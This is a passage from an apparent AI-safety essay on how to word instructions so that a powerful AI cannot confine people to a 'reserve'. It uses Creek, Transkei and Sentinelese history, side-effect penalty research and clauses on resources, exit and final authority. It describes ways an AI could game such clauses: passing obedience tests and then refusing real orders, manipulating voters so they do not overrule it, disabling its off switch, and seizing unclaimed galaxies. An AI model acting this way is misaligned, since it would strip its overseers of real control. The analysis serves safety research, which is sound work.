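| 1832–33 | Took all the Creeks' eastern land and promised them a permanent home in the West, where they would govern themselves |
| 1856 | Promised that no state or territory would ever include any of the new land |
| 1866 | Took part of it for 30 cents an acre and set the rest apart "forever" |
| 1898 | Abolished the Creek courts |
| 1901 | Agreed with the Creeks to divide the land into private plots |
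| 1906 | Gave the president power to replace their principal chief, limited their council to 30 days of meetings a year and took over their schools |
| 1907 | Admitted Oklahoma, which included all the Creek land, as a state |
| 1936 | Allowed the Creeks to adopt a new constitution |

Most of these measures were modest compared with abolishing the nation, and each left the Creeks with some powers. In 1906 they still had a government, but the president could choose its head. It would have been hard to name the year their self-government stopped being real, and people in a reserve under AI rule might have the same difficulty.

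The case began with Jimcy McGirt, a member of the Seminole Nation whom Oklahoma had convicted of serious sexual offences. He argued that the offences took place on the Creek reservation, where Oklahoma had no authority to try him. The Supreme Court agreed by five votes to four. Gorsuch, writing for the majority, accepted that Congress could break its promise of a reservation, but wrote that it "must say so". Congress had taken a great deal from the Creeks without saying that the reservation no longer existed. Oklahoma had prosecuted Native Americans there for about a century, but the Court held that this long unlawful practice had not changed the law.

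The decision affected a reservation that, according to the dissent, covers three million acres and most of the city of Tulsa. The dissenting justices expected the same reasoning to revive four more reservations. Together with the Creeks' land, these would cover 19 million acres with 1.8 million residents, only 10 to 15 percent of them Native American. The case shows that exact wording can matter nearly two centuries later, but the ruling was about who may prosecute whom and didn't return any land.

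Oklahoma also used a 2005 law that let it take over federal environmental programmes on tribal land. Congress had added the law to a transport bill at the last moment, and after the McGirt decision the state used it to claim 26 programmes. The federal government approved the request in 2020, withdrew its approval the next year, approved it again in January 2025 on condition that Oklahoma consult the tribes, and dropped the condition that May. The Pawnee Nation sued, but in October 2026 a federal court ruled against it by two votes to one, as Wild reported in *Court Upholds Environmental Protection Agency's Authority Over Tribal Lands in Oklahoma* (2026). Oklahoma therefore keeps the authority and doesn't have to consult the tribes.

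Who governs eastern Oklahoma is still disputed. In November 2026, a federal appeals court heard one case on whether the Osage Nation still has a reservation and another on the Muscogee Nation's authority over members of other tribes (Pablo, 2026, *U.S. appeals court to hear two major Oklahoma tribal sovereignty cases*).

A rule that Congress can break its promises only by saying so plainly has some force in the United States, because judges outside Congress apply it and politicians may suffer politically for openly breaking a promise. An AI could announce that it was breaking a promise without suffering any consequences.

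### Independence without resources

South Africa's white government used self-government to exclude Black South Africans. Its laws set aside about 13 percent of the land for them, though they made up roughly 70 percent of the population. It divided this land into ten "homelands", assigned each to an ethnic group (the Xhosa were given two), and planned to make them independent. Transkei, a homeland for Xhosa speakers on the south-east coast, was the first to be declared independent.

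In 1963 Transkei received an assembly with 45 elected members and 64 chiefs. Opponents of the homeland policy won most of the elected seats, but the chiefs, who depended on the South African government for their salaries, gave the leadership to Kaiser Matanzima, who supported the policy. Transkei became independent on 26 October 1976, with its own parliament and flag, and later its own army. The same day, the UN General Assembly voted by 134 to none to call on governments not to recognise it. South Africa was the only established state that recognised it.

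When Transkei became independent, South Africa withdrew citizenship from the Xhosa speakers it had assigned to the territory. They included more than a million people who lived and worked elsewhere in South Africa, some of whom had never been to Transkei. If every Black South African were assigned to an independent homeland, South Africa would eventually have no Black citizens left to demand a vote.

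Transkei also had little industry, and depended on South Africa for most of its budget and on wages that migrant workers sent home. In 1978 Matanzima broke off diplomatic relations with South Africa over a land dispute, but he kept taking its money and restored relations two years later. South Africa reabsorbed Transkei in 1994, when all its citizens could vote in a national election for the first time.

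More sovereignty can therefore leave people with less power. An AI that wanted to honour human self-government might offer Australia complete independence and treat everywhere else as foreign territory where people had no rights. Even if people had sovereignty over the whole Earth, they would have no more say over the rest of the galaxy than Transkei had over Johannesburg.

Many Native Americans had a different complaint, that the United States pressed them to merge into the larger nation. Congress, which held power over their reservations, made all Native Americans citizens in 1924. This gave them a claim to vote in congressional elections, though some states kept them from voting for decades. People in a reserve would probably want both a government of their own and some control over the AI that surrounds it.

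### A people left alone

North Sentinel Island, in the Bay of Bengal, belongs to India. It covers about 60 square kilometres and probably has between a few dozen and a few hundred inhabitants, though nobody has been able to count them. Under a 1956 regulation, India treats the island as a reserve and forbids outsiders to land. It also patrols the surrounding sea. The islanders attack most people who come ashore. They killed two fishermen in 2006 and John Allen Chau, an American missionary, in 2018, and the Indian authorities did not pursue them for it.

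The islanders' community is closer to a real reserve than any other that exists today. The islanders pay no taxes, obey no outside laws and need no supplies. The state around them is far stronger and has mostly kept its word for decades, which is some evidence that such an arrangement can last.

It has also required very little of India. The island makes up about 1/55,000 of the country's territory, and nobody has found anything there that India badly wants. The Jarawa, who live on larger islands nearby, have fared worse. India built a main road through their forest, and traffic kept using it after the Supreme Court ordered sections closed in 2002.

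The Sentinelese have no say in the rules that protect them, and probably don't know the rules exist. In 1991 government anthropologists met them peacefully and handed out coconuts. India stopped such visits later that decade, partly for fear of bringing in diseases. That was probably right, but the islanders had no part in the decision. In 2018, a few months before Chau's death, India dropped one of the permits that foreigners needed to visit 29 islands, including theirs. Other rules still forbade landing, so the change may have mattered little, but it might have killed islanders, and nobody could have consulted them about it.

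They also can't stop other people from making the sea warm and rise. An AI could likewise leave people on Earth entirely alone while it changed their sky.

### Where the comparison breaks

Yudkowsky uses Native American history to argue that trade won't protect people from a superintelligence. Europeans could have traded with Native Americans and left them their land, but the inhabitants' labour wasn't necessarily worth more to the Europeans than the land was. The history of allotment fits his argument well.

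Some past reserves are a better guide to AI rule than others. Settlers arrived in their millions and wanted farmland, so somebody nearby wanted every acre left to a tribe. An AI with the rest of the planet, or the galaxy, might have little use for Australia. If it cared even slightly about people, it could behave more like India, which leaves the people of North Sentinel Island alone. But an AI that was still short of energy or minerals would be closer to the settlers, and it would be shortest of both in the early years after a takeover.

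South Africa wanted labour as well as land, which helped to undo apartheid. Its mines and factories depended on Black workers, whose strikes and unions put pressure on the government throughout the 1970s and 1980s. A ruling AI wouldn't need anyone's work. Nesov takes this as a reason to expect better treatment, since an AI would gain nothing by exploiting people. Kulveit and colleagues see the loss of a restraint on rulers. Both can be right, since people whose work isn't needed might be safe from exploitation but have no way to resist neglect.

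The stronger powers were also divided. The federal government sued settlers over the Milk River. Some senators hesitated to dissolve the Creek tribe in 1906 partly because doing so might have given land to railway companies they already thought too powerful. Judges, voters and foreign governments could all be persuaded, though it sometimes took a very long time. American opinion turned against allotment in the 1920s, and sanctions helped to end white rule in South Africa. A single AI, or many copies of one, might have no factions to play off against each other and no successors with different opinions. Several AIs with different goals would give people more divisions to exploit, but they might also fight over the reserve.

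In other respects an AI could be more trustworthy than a government. The United States often lost control of its own settlers, who moved onto tribal land before Congress had acted, and each new Congress could break the promises of earlier ones. An AI with stable goals and obedient machines would have neither problem. The fall in tribal land from 138 million acres to 48 million is therefore a poor guide to how much land a human reserve would lose, since the reserve might stay intact for a very long time or be taken entirely within hours.

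The Creeks could bargain over the words of a treaty, but they had no influence over what Congress would want in 1898 or 1906. People who build an AI write the promise and also train the system that will interpret it. If the training works, it can give the AI a reason to keep the promise; otherwise its makers will be relying on the words alone, as the Creeks did.

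## Clauses on scope and resources

An instruction that rules out reserves would have to cover both the decisions people make and the energy and matter they control. People who decide everything inside a territory can still be poor and dependent, and people with a vast income can still have no influence over what happens to them. A good clause would rule out the Earth, continent and list cases, and leave an AI no easy way to create some other reserve while following the wording. It also shouldn't forbid things that people would want.

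### Every matter that affects people

One way to repair "in control" is to say which matters people control:

> People decide every matter that affects them.

According to what political theorists call the all-affected principle, everyone affected by a decision should have a right to take part in making it. Lagerspetz (2015) explains in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* that theorists hoped it would settle who belongs in a democracy. A vote can't settle that, because someone would first have to decide who may vote.

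The draft excludes the list case because the AI decides many unlisted matters that affect people. It excludes the continent case because people didn't decide to move to Australia. In the Earth case, the draft would let people decide about rival AIs, since a ban on them would probably bring inspections and surveillance to Earth. Whether it gives people any say over the galaxies depends on what "affects" means.

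If it means causing something to happen to people, the clause doesn't cover most of the universe. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that because space is expanding, a light signal sent from Earth today could only ever reach galaxies that are now within 16.5 billion light years. An AI that travelled at almost the speed of light to a galaxy more than halfway to that limit would arrive too late for any signal, or any other effect of what it did there, ever to reach Earth. About seven-eighths of the galaxies within reach are more than halfway to the limit, because the outer half of the radius contains seven-eighths of the volume.

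In 2007 the philosopher Robert Goodin argued that this reading leads to paradoxes, because whom a decision affects often depends on its outcome. Suppose an AI is deciding whether to offer people a star or keep it. Offering the star would change people's lives, so they would have a right to take part in the decision. But keeping it would change nothing on Earth, so the AI could remove that right by deciding against them.

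Goodin concluded that the principle must include everyone a decision could possibly affect. Any dollar or hour could go to some other use, so he accepted that in principle "virtually everyone" should have a vote on "virtually everything", though he admitted this isn't feasible. On his reading, the draft excludes the Earth case, because any galaxy the AI takes might have gone to people. But the draft would then also stop a village from running its own school without the votes of the rest of the world.

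Lagerspetz gives the example of a decision that affects a thousand people, but on which a million unaffected people can also vote. Goodin thought this would do no harm, because the unaffected people would vote at random and cancel one another out. But a million random votes typically produce a margin of about 1,000 one way or the other, so they would defeat a unanimous thousand about one time in six. Lagerspetz's more serious objection is that people don't vote at random on matters that don't concern them. They often vote out of prejudice, or because they disapprove of how their neighbours live.

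Hultin Rosenberg (2020), in *The All-Affected Principle Reconsidered*, proposes a middle course. He would include everyone affected by the foreseeable consequences of decisions that a state has the legal authority and the capacity to take. An AI that had seized power would have no legal authority for anything, so a clause modelled on this would have to rely on capacity:

> People decide, individually or together, every matter on which the AI could act in a way that would foreseeably affect them, including by taking what they could otherwise have used.

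This clause excludes all three cases, because an AI that can settle the galaxies can foresee that people would lose the chance to do so. It lets people decide personal and local matters without a world vote, though they would still need some way to agree on which matters are local. But applying its last few words requires guessing what people could have used without the AI, and the AI would probably make that guess.

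The easiest way to get around such a clause is to change who counts as affected. If AIs have interests, the all-affected principle may give them a right to take part in decisions, and a trillion copies of one AI could outvote eight billion people on everything, including the use of Earth. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle*, ask whether the principle allows, forbids or even requires giving more weight to the votes of those with more at stake. An AI with plans for a galaxy could argue that it has more at stake there than anyone on Earth. The clause must therefore reserve the decision for people rather than just give them a part in it.

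A clause on scope also has to cover people who don't exist yet. Lagerspetz leaves future generations out of the principle because they can't take part in politics now. But they would gain most from the galaxies, and if only living people count, an AI that took everything beyond Earth would be taking something that hardly any of them could have used.

### No less control than a baseline

The guess about what people could otherwise have used is a guess about a baseline. A clause could make the comparison explicit:

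> The AI leaves people no less control than they have at the baseline.

Researchers have studied baselines for a much smaller problem. A robot told to carry a box across a room may break a vase on the way, because nobody mentioned the vase. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, discourage this by changing the robot's reward at every step to

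r − β · d(actual state, baseline state)

where r is the reward for the task, d measures how far the world has moved from the baseline, and β sets how much that counts. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, use a similar penalty, and point out that each baseline assumes something about what in the world already suits people's goals.

| Baseline | What the present is compared with | What is assumed to suit people already |
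|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the AI began | The way things were at the start |
| Inaction | The world as it would be now if the AI had never acted | The processes under way at the start |
| Stepwise inaction | The world as it would be if the AI had skipped its latest action | The processes under way now, including people's responses to the AI |

As Heitzig and Potham observe, these penalties measure what the AI could still do or reach. A clause about human control would need to measure human power instead, which would raise all the difficulties shown in the worked example in bits.

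If the baseline is the starting state, people must have at least as much control as they had on the day the AI began. This rules out the continent and list cases. The Earth case would pass without its ban on rivals, because people have never controlled a galaxy and so would not lose one. An AI strong enough not to fear anything people built could therefore lift the ban, leave them the Earth and take everything else. The baseline is also lower if people have handed much of their economy to other AIs before this one starts.

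This baseline would also forbid changes that people choose. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a grid world where a conveyor belt carried a dish of sushi towards a hungry person. The robot's task had nothing to do with the sushi, but with two of the three distance measures they tried, the robot took the dish off the belt because eating the sushi is irreversible. Similarly, an AI bound to preserve people's original control might stop a country from dismantling its nuclear weapons, or a family from selling its farm to a company run by AIs.

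The inaction baseline avoids this because the person would have eaten the sushi without the robot. It is also the natural way to think about a loss. Bales, for instance, describes disenfranchisement as losing whatever influence "we would otherwise have". If people would have settled the galaxies, this baseline excludes the Earth case.

Nobody can know how many galaxies people would have reached without AI. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) estimates that a civilisation starting from Earth could reach 4.13 billion galaxies at 99 percent of the speed of light, 762 million at 80 percent, and 116 million at 50 percent. The speed of the ships alone changes the answer 36-fold, and people might not have wanted to go or might have destroyed themselves first. An AI could also argue, sincerely and perhaps correctly, that if it had never run, a rival company would have launched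 a worse one a month later and everybody would have died. By that comparison any reserve, even a single shelter, would be enough.

The inaction baseline has another defect, which Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting. They rewarded a robot for taking a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. Under many of the penalties they tried, the robot rescued the vase, collected the reward and put the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken if the robot had done nothing. An AI that had prevented a war could similarly have a reason to bring about the losses it had prevented.

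The words "no less" should help, since they count only losses of control. But an AI could then count the rescue in its favour. If a war would have killed half of humanity and left the rest in ruins, people moved to Australia might still have more control than they would have had without the AI. Counting only losses can also make a system harder to switch off. Krakovna and colleagues found that with the inaction baseline, robots penalised only for losses disabled their off switch, while robots penalised for any change did not. An AI bound by the draft could disable its switch for the same reason the robot in Heitzig and Potham's example disabled its destroy button.

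Stepwise inaction prevents offsetting by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment. The robot is penalised at most once for moving the vase and gains nothing by putting it back. This baseline did best in Krakovna and colleagues' experiments. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on Turner and colleagues' comparison with a baseline action, adjusting the strength of the penalty as the system runs to limit how often bad outcomes occur over time.

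This clause suits a robot in a room full of vases, but it would be a disastrous limit on a ruler. Once an AI controls everything beyond Earth, doing nothing means keeping that control, so the Earth case satisfies the clause, as do the other two cases. The clause could matter only while the AI was taking control, and even then it might not protect the galaxies, because nobody controls a galaxy when a probe leaves for it.

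Krakovna and colleagues describe a robot driving a car on a winding road. Doing nothing at any moment would mean a crash, so a robot compared with that baseline isn't penalised for spilling coffee in the car. The same problem arises if an AI runs all the food deliveries to Australia. Doing nothing would mean famine, so the AI could cancel an election, keep delivering food, and still leave people with more control than they would have under that baseline.

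*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a more promising reference point, which the researcher Vanessa Kosoy proposed in 2021. Her agent can hand any decision to a human, and the baseline is how well an agent would do if it always did so. A clause could borrow the idea:

> The AI leaves people no less control than if it had referred every choice to them.

This excludes all three cases unless people would have chosen them. It doesn't depend on what would have happened in a world without the AI, and it forbids little that people would want, because they could have told the AI to go ahead in answer to any question. But Kosoy's baseline concerns performance, so an AI could satisfy her version even if it seized the galaxies, as long as it used them better than people would have. The draft avoids this by measuring control. The remaining problem is that the AI decides how people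 would have answered, or discards the answers it dislikes before asking them, as it did with the energy plans.

### A fixed amount of power

Scope clauses leave open how much people have to work with. In the simplest resource clause, they keep what they use today:

> People control at least 20 terawatts of power.

The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026) puts the world's total energy supply in 2025 at just over 600 exajoules, which is an average of about 19 terawatts. Suppose that people and the AI each start with 20 terawatts, people stay there, and the AI doubles its power every year. The Sun puts out 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, which is 1.9 × 10¹³ times as much as 20 terawatts, so the AI needs

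log₂(1.9 × 10¹³) ≈ 44 doublings

to match it.

| Years | The AI's power | People's share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 terawatts | 50% |
| 10 | 20,000 terawatts | 0.1% |
| 20 | 2 × 10¹⁹ watts | One millionth |
| 30 | 2 × 10²² watts | One billionth |
| 44 | 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, the Sun's entire output | 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

Armstrong and Sandberg describe growth faster than yearly doubling. They imagine robots that start with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury and use the power to mine the planet, turn the material into solar collectors and launch them into orbit around the Sun. Each batch of collectors takes five years to process and place, then powers more mining. The robots use up Mercury in 31 years, with most of the material leaving in the last four. This works out at about one doubling every seven months.

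The draft does not exclude any of the three cases. An AI could supply 20 terawatts to Australia, or to people who decide only a short list of matters. Earth receives thousands of times that much power from the sun. Human energy supply grew 1.7 percent in 2025 and would multiply more than fivefold in a century at that rate, so 20 terawatts would not be enough for long. A guaranteed amount of one resource can also be useless without another, as the tribes at Fort Belknap found when they had land but no water.

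A practical advantage of the clause is that people could check it with their own meters. They wouldn't need to know how much the AI had, which they might be able to learn only from the AI itself if it had machines around other stars. The clause forbids very little, so it would make sense as a minimum alongside a stronger clause.

### A fixed share

A share grows with the total:

> People control at least half of all the energy and matter that anyone controls.

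This excludes all three cases, and an AI that wanted to double its power would have to double people's power too. Half is arbitrary, but the size of the share matters a great deal. If it were one billionth, the clause would still exclude the Earth case, because Earth catches only about half a billionth of the Sun's light. But a billionth of the galaxies within reach is four galaxies, or about 50 stars for each person alive today, so people with that share could be unimaginably rich and still live in a reserve.

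One way to judge whether a share is generous is to compare it with what people would lose by delaying superintelligence. The distance that light from Earth can still cover shrinks by about one light year every year. With Ord's radius of 16.5 billion light years, the reachable volume shrinks each year by about one part in 5.5 billion, or less than one of its 4 billion galaxies. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that humanity could wait as long as a thousand years before creating superintelligence and still get far more than a sliver. At that rate, a thousand-year wait would lose people about 750 galaxies, whereas accepting a billionth would leave them with four. People confident of surviving the wait and keeping control afterwards should refuse even 99.99 percent. People who expect to die before then could reasonably accept much less.

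For the first 30 years in the table above, a billionth of the total would be less than 20 terawatts. A clause with a small share would therefore need the fixed amount as well, so that people's minimum was

max(20 terawatts, s × total)

where s is their share. If s were a half, the share would exceed the fixed amount as soon as the AI began to grow.

The easiest way around a clause that gives people half of all the power in use is to take things that nobody controls yet. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that a swarm of collectors around the Sun could launch 40 probes at 99 percent of the speed of light to each galaxy within reach, using less than two and a half hours of the swarm's output. Each probe would carry a 30-gram machine that could build copies of itself on arrival. With half the swarm, an AI could launch them all in under five hours. People would have half of all the power in use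 throughout, but the AI would claim the rest of the reachable universe over the following billions of years. The estimate is sensitive to how much dust lies between galaxies and how efficient the engines are, but even if the launches took a century, the AI would still get there first.

A better clause would count such claims:

> People control at least half of all the energy and matter that anyone controls or has sent machines to claim.

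If a clause gave people half the galaxies, an AI could still choose which half. If human ships could travel at no more than half the speed of light, about 97 percent of the 4.13 billion galaxies would be beyond their reach. The AI could assign people 2 billion of the unreachable ones and keep every galaxy they could visit. The clause would therefore also have to require that people's half be as accessible and useful as the AI's, which would lead to arguments about what makes a galaxy useful.

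A fixed share also forbids some things people might want. If people decided that 60 percent of the galaxies should go to AIs they regarded as humanity's descendants, the clause would prevent it. If people were content with Earth, they would still have to take a star whenever an AI took one, or the AI would have to stop growing. The clause also does not specify how people divide their half, so one family could hold all of it.

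### Who controls a star that an AI manages

An AI could also satisfy a resource clause on paper while keeping control of the resources. Suppose a register assigns people half of the Sun's output, or 1.9 × 10²⁶ watts, but the AI runs all the collectors. It sends people 20 terawatts and uses the rest for projects that it says are for their benefit. People then direct only about a ten-trillionth of what they own. A young child who inherits a company is in a similar position, because a guardian runs the company and gives the child pocket money.

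Ownership matters for what people can do with it. Kulveit and colleagues, whom Chin and colleagues quote, worry about people who are "unable to meaningfully command resources". Chin and colleagues themselves give the example of a farmer who can't cook and stays hungry despite a great harvest. Their requirements for control suggest a test for ownership:

People control a resource only if they can find out how the AI is using it, order a different use even if the AI opposes it, and have that order carried out.

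This applies the control loop to property. It excludes the register trick, but it counts an AI-run power station as human-controlled if the AI really follows the owners' orders.

The phrase "including one that the AI opposes" is essential, because an AI might fulfil a million orders for swimming pools and concert halls without receiving one that it wanted to refuse. People could test the AI with larger orders, such as telling it on random dates to switch off a tenth of its collectors for a day. But an AI that wanted to appear obedient could comply with every test and refuse the first order that would really weaken it. Past obedience is better evidence if the AI couldn't have told the tests from real orders. People would have even stronger evidence if some of the collectors ran on machines that the AI didn't build and couldn't override, though those machines would need their own engineers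 and might be much slower.

Chin and colleagues also require enough capacity to deal with disturbances, which legal ownership alone doesn't provide. People who own a star but have no ships can't defend it or move anything there, so the AI that protects the star has at least as much power over it as they do.

Taken literally, the test would exclude much that people already regard as theirs. Most people don't know what their pension fund owns, and no one person can redirect a public reservoir. The test should therefore apply to what people could do together if they tried, with whatever advisers they needed. It would still exclude a forest that a trust has promised never to cut down, if no one can release the trust from that promise. That seems acceptable, since the drafters could list such exceptions by name, and an AI would gain little from an exception for a forest.

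### Delegation and the claims of AIs

A common objection to broad clauses is that they would make AI useless. If people must decide every matter, somebody has to approve each train timetable and drug dose, and no AI could act faster than a committee. But people can give up control at a lower level and keep it at a higher one, as a delivery company does when its drivers choose their own routes. The players in Bales's basketball example don't lose power to their coach either. The clause could allow for this:

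> People decide every matter, or choose who decides it.

If people can delegate decisions to an AI, they can hand over timetables, but they can also hand over everything beyond Earth, and an AI with better arguments than anyone else's might persuade them to do it. Letting people delegate only what they can take back would guard against this, but it would also forbid any permanent promise, including some that people might want to make. They couldn't permanently give an AI a star in return for its help, or sign a treaty that it could rely on. An AI that had interests of its own, and knew that people could cancel any bargain, would have less reason to bargain with them and more reason to seize what it wanted. This is a real disadvantage if such an AI already exists and is strong enough to resist, but a much smaller one if people are still deciding what to build.

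The other objection is that the clauses treat AIs as property. According to Chin and colleagues, the philosopher Sven Nyholm argued in 2022 that controlling oneself is usually good but controlling others can amount to slavery, so some forms of control over AIs might be wrong. Vacek replied in 2023, defending limited but considerable control. A scope clause that gives people every decision would prevent an AI from running its own life, even if it had a claim to do so. A share clause is less restrictive, because AIs could own whatever people don't.

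Drafters could reserve something for AIs in the text, but an AI could then make copies of itself, each with a claim. The text could instead give AIs nothing and leave people free to grant them rights later. This is safer for people, who could correct a mistaken refusal as long as they stayed in control but might never correct a mistaken grant of rights. It would also make people the judges of claims against themselves, as Congress was when the Supreme Court told the Kiowas and Comanches to take their complaint to Congress. If AIs can suffer, a later correction would not undo what they had suffered in the meantime.

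A limited compromise would cap the total resources that all AIs together may hold, however many there are, and let only people raise the cap. An AI would then gain nothing by copying itself, and people could be generous without risking everything at once. People would have to set the first cap before they knew whether AIs have any claims at all.

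## Clauses on territory, exit and the power to change the boundary

People could own a guaranteed share of all energy and matter and still have nowhere to go. Terms that suit the people who write them may also not suit their descendants. An instruction could therefore also cover which places must stay open, what happens if people want to leave, and who can change the terms.

### Places an AI may not close

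A clause on territory could be very short:

> No AI closes any place to people.

This excludes the continent case, where the AI guards the Australian coast, and the Earth case if the AI turns human ships back. It doesn't exclude the list case, because people there already live wherever they like.

Read literally, it would also stop an AI from locking a reactor hall or a medicine cupboard. People close many places themselves. In 2019 the board that manages Uluru, where Aboriginal owners hold a majority of seats, ended climbing on the rock, and India forbids outsiders to land on North Sentinel Island. An AI that enforced such a rule would be carrying out a human decision, so the clause needs an exception:

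> No AI closes any place to people, unless people decided to close it and can open it again.

Without the last five words, a single vote could close the rest of the universe for good.

An AI could get around this version by reaching empty places first. If it covered Mercury with solar collectors, it would expel no one and need no guards, but human visitors would have nowhere to land. In an essay on how to treat agents with different values, Carlsmith separates the worry that AIs will kill people, steal from them and overthrow their governments, which existing norms plainly forbid, from the worry that AIs' values will determine the future. To isolate the second, he imagines kind, law-abiding humans whose main wish is to fill their own homes and warehouses with paperclips. A liberal society would leave them alone. Carlsmith stresses that he doesn't expect misaligned AIs to be like this, but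 an AI that took only unowned planets would resemble the paperclip collectors more than an invading army.

He also asks when something becomes "someone's", and people have answered that in several ways. John Locke thought that a person could take unowned land by working it if they left "enough, and as good" for others. A family that fences one field in an empty valley meets that condition, but an AI that fills every reachable galaxy doesn't. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 is stricter and forbids states to claim any part of space, even by using or occupying it. But a 2015 American law lets citizens own what they mine there, so a company could take an asteroid apart without claiming it, and an AI could do the same to Mercury. The clause would therefore have to cover filling a place, using it up and making it unfit to live in, as well as closing it.

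That broader clause rules out the Earth case, but people would have to approve every AI mine on every asteroid, or else give a general permission that an AI could stretch. Galaxies also move permanently out of reach every year, so if the AI had to wait until human ships were ready, some of the places the clause protects might be lost before anyone reached them. It would be better for people if the AI went first and gave up each place when they asked.

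### What a right to leave must include

A clause on exit could start from a familiar right:

> Anyone may leave.

The Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) gives everyone the right to leave any country and to return to their own, but no general right to enter another. A person can therefore have the right to leave a country but no other country that will admit them.

Leaving can also work as a threat. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1970 that an organisation often learns it is failing when customers or members leave, because it loses their money or their work. From 1964 East Germany let pensioners visit the West while its guards shot at younger people who tried to cross, partly because it needed the younger people's labour. An AI that needs nobody's labour does not have that reason to keep people in, but it also has no reason to treat them better to stop them leaving. A right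 to leave would therefore help only those who left, so people would need a practical way to go.

Leaving Earth takes a lot of energy. The escape speed is about 11.2 kilometres per second, so each kilogram needs at least

½v² = ½(11,200)² ≈ 63 million joules

Eight billion people, each taking one tonne including their own weight, would need about 500 exajoules to escape Earth's gravity. That is ten months of the world's energy supply, and real rockets would use many times more. A ship carrying 100 people, with 100 tonnes each, would need about 4,500 exajoules to reach a tenth of the speed of light. That is more than seven years of the world's supply, not counting the energy to slow down, and the trip to the nearest star would take over 40 years. People left with only today's energy supply would be practically unable to leave the solar system, even if they were free to.

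| What people need in order to leave | How an AI could withhold it and still let anyone leave |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of what is outside | It describes the outside as deadly, and nobody can check |
| Ships and fuel | It allows ships but owns every shipyard |
| A destination | It has already occupied every place worth reaching |
| Company | It lets people go one at a time, so no community can move |
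| Independence on arrival | It governs the destination under the same rules |

The clause would therefore have to guarantee much more:

> Anyone may leave, alone or with others, and the AI provides transport, energy and a place where they can live without depending on it.

This excludes the continent case, and also the Earth case if the AI has to give up stars to settlers who ask for them. In the list case, people mainly need a place where the AI doesn't decide the unlisted matters, and only the last few words give them that.

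An AI might still satisfy the clause by building a second reserve. People could then choose between two planets and grow their own food on either, but they would have no say over anything beyond them. The clause would also forbid restrictions that people want, such as imprisoning criminals and quarantining someone with a dangerous infection. Drafters could list exceptions for these. It is harder to decide how much each traveller may ask for, because one person might ask for a galaxy, and harder still to deal with people who want to leave to build a rival AI. An AI enforcing a ban on rivals would have reason to search every ship and watch every colony, so people who left the reserve would still live under its rule.

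### The final say

The territorial and exit clauses both fix some terms in advance. Another clause would leave the terms open:

> People can redraw the boundary, or change the list, at any time.

German lawyers use the term *Kompetenz-Kompetenz* for the authority to decide how far one's own authority extends. On this view, when several bodies hold power under a constitution, the highest is the one that decides the limits of the others. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (2009) relied on this idea in its judgment on the Treaty of Lisbon, which reorganised the European Union. It held that Germany could transfer many powers and did not have to keep any fixed number or type. But the Union could hold only the powers its member states had conferred on it, and Germany could not agree to a treaty that let the Union extend those powers by itself.

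The judges saw that the Union could also extend its powers by interpreting the treaties, if no outside body could check its interpretation. They therefore kept the right to declare an EU measure inapplicable in Germany if it went beyond the powers the treaties gave the Union. They also stopped Germany from completing ratification until a new law gave parliament more say over later changes.

By this standard the AI is the highest authority in all three reserves, however much it leaves to people. The clause would give people that authority, so none of the three could last against their wishes. In Australia, for example, they could vote on the first day to reopen the other continents. The clause also meets one of Chin and colleagues' conditions for being in control, that people can change their goals when circumstances change.

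The power to change the boundary can't replace the other clauses. People could use it to vote for any of them later, but a vote can't restore what an AI has already used up. If people extended the boundary to Mercury in 2200, they might receive a cloud of solar collectors instead of a planet. They might also be unable to recall machines already on their way to the most distant galaxies.

The clause also depends on what happens when people and the AI disagree. In 2020 the German court declared that the EU's highest court had overstepped its powers in a ruling about the European Central Bank. Each court claimed the right to decide the limits of its own authority. The European Commission began legal proceedings against Germany, then dropped them after the German government gave assurances. The dispute could be settled this way because neither side could overpower the other, whereas an AI that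 rejected a human vote wouldn't have to negotiate.

The other clauses also protect people from one another, since a majority with the final say could otherwise confine a minority to an island. Under German law, no treaty or constitutional amendment can override a few principles, including human dignity and democracy. An instruction could protect a few clauses in the same way, such as the right to leave and a minimum amount of energy, so that no vote could take them from anyone.

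People might also vote to give the final say away. In 1961 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished between an all-powerful parliament that keeps its full power for ever, and so can never bind its successors, and one that can use its power once to limit itself. The words "at any time" make sense only if people's power is of the lasting kind. A vote to let the AI set the boundary would then count only until people changed their minds. As with delegation, people could never make a permanent bargain with an AI, even one they wanted.

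### People who vote to stay inside

An AI could obey every vote and still keep its reserve by persuading people to vote for it. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) explains why even a well-meaning AI might do this. If it is sure of its goal and its own competence, it sees human intervention only as a risk. An AI whose goal is human welfare can't remove that risk by killing everyone, but it could make people less likely to overrule it by influencing them or becoming indispensable, and neither has to make anyone worse off. Clark distinguishes people's capacity to intervene from their propensity to do so. A right to vote protects the capacity, but an AI could leave that intact and reduce the propensity to almost zero.

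He also works out when the harm done by manipulation would deter such an AI. In a simplified form, manipulation doesn't pay if

(n / N) × h ≥ g

where n is the number of people who can overrule the AI, N is the whole population, h is the fraction of their welfare that those n people lose by being manipulated, and g is the fraction of its goal that the AI would gain. Suppose that 10,000 officials and engineers can overrule an AI that serves eight billion people. Even if manipulation destroyed all their welfare, it would pay whenever the AI gained more than one part in 800,000. If every adult shared the power, n/N would be about 0.7, which is much safer. But people who have been talked into something usually go on living much as before. If h were 1 percent, manipulation would pay for any gain above 0.7 percent, and if the AI counted only happiness, h might be zero.

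Clark allows for several exceptions. An AI that is unsure what it should want, or expects people to catch its mistakes, has a reason to let them overrule it. An AI whose idea of welfare includes people's informed self-government would lose something by manipulating them. The incentive is weakest when people hardly ever intervene, because the AI then has little to gain. That last exception offers little reassurance in a reserve, where people might have stopped intervening long ago.

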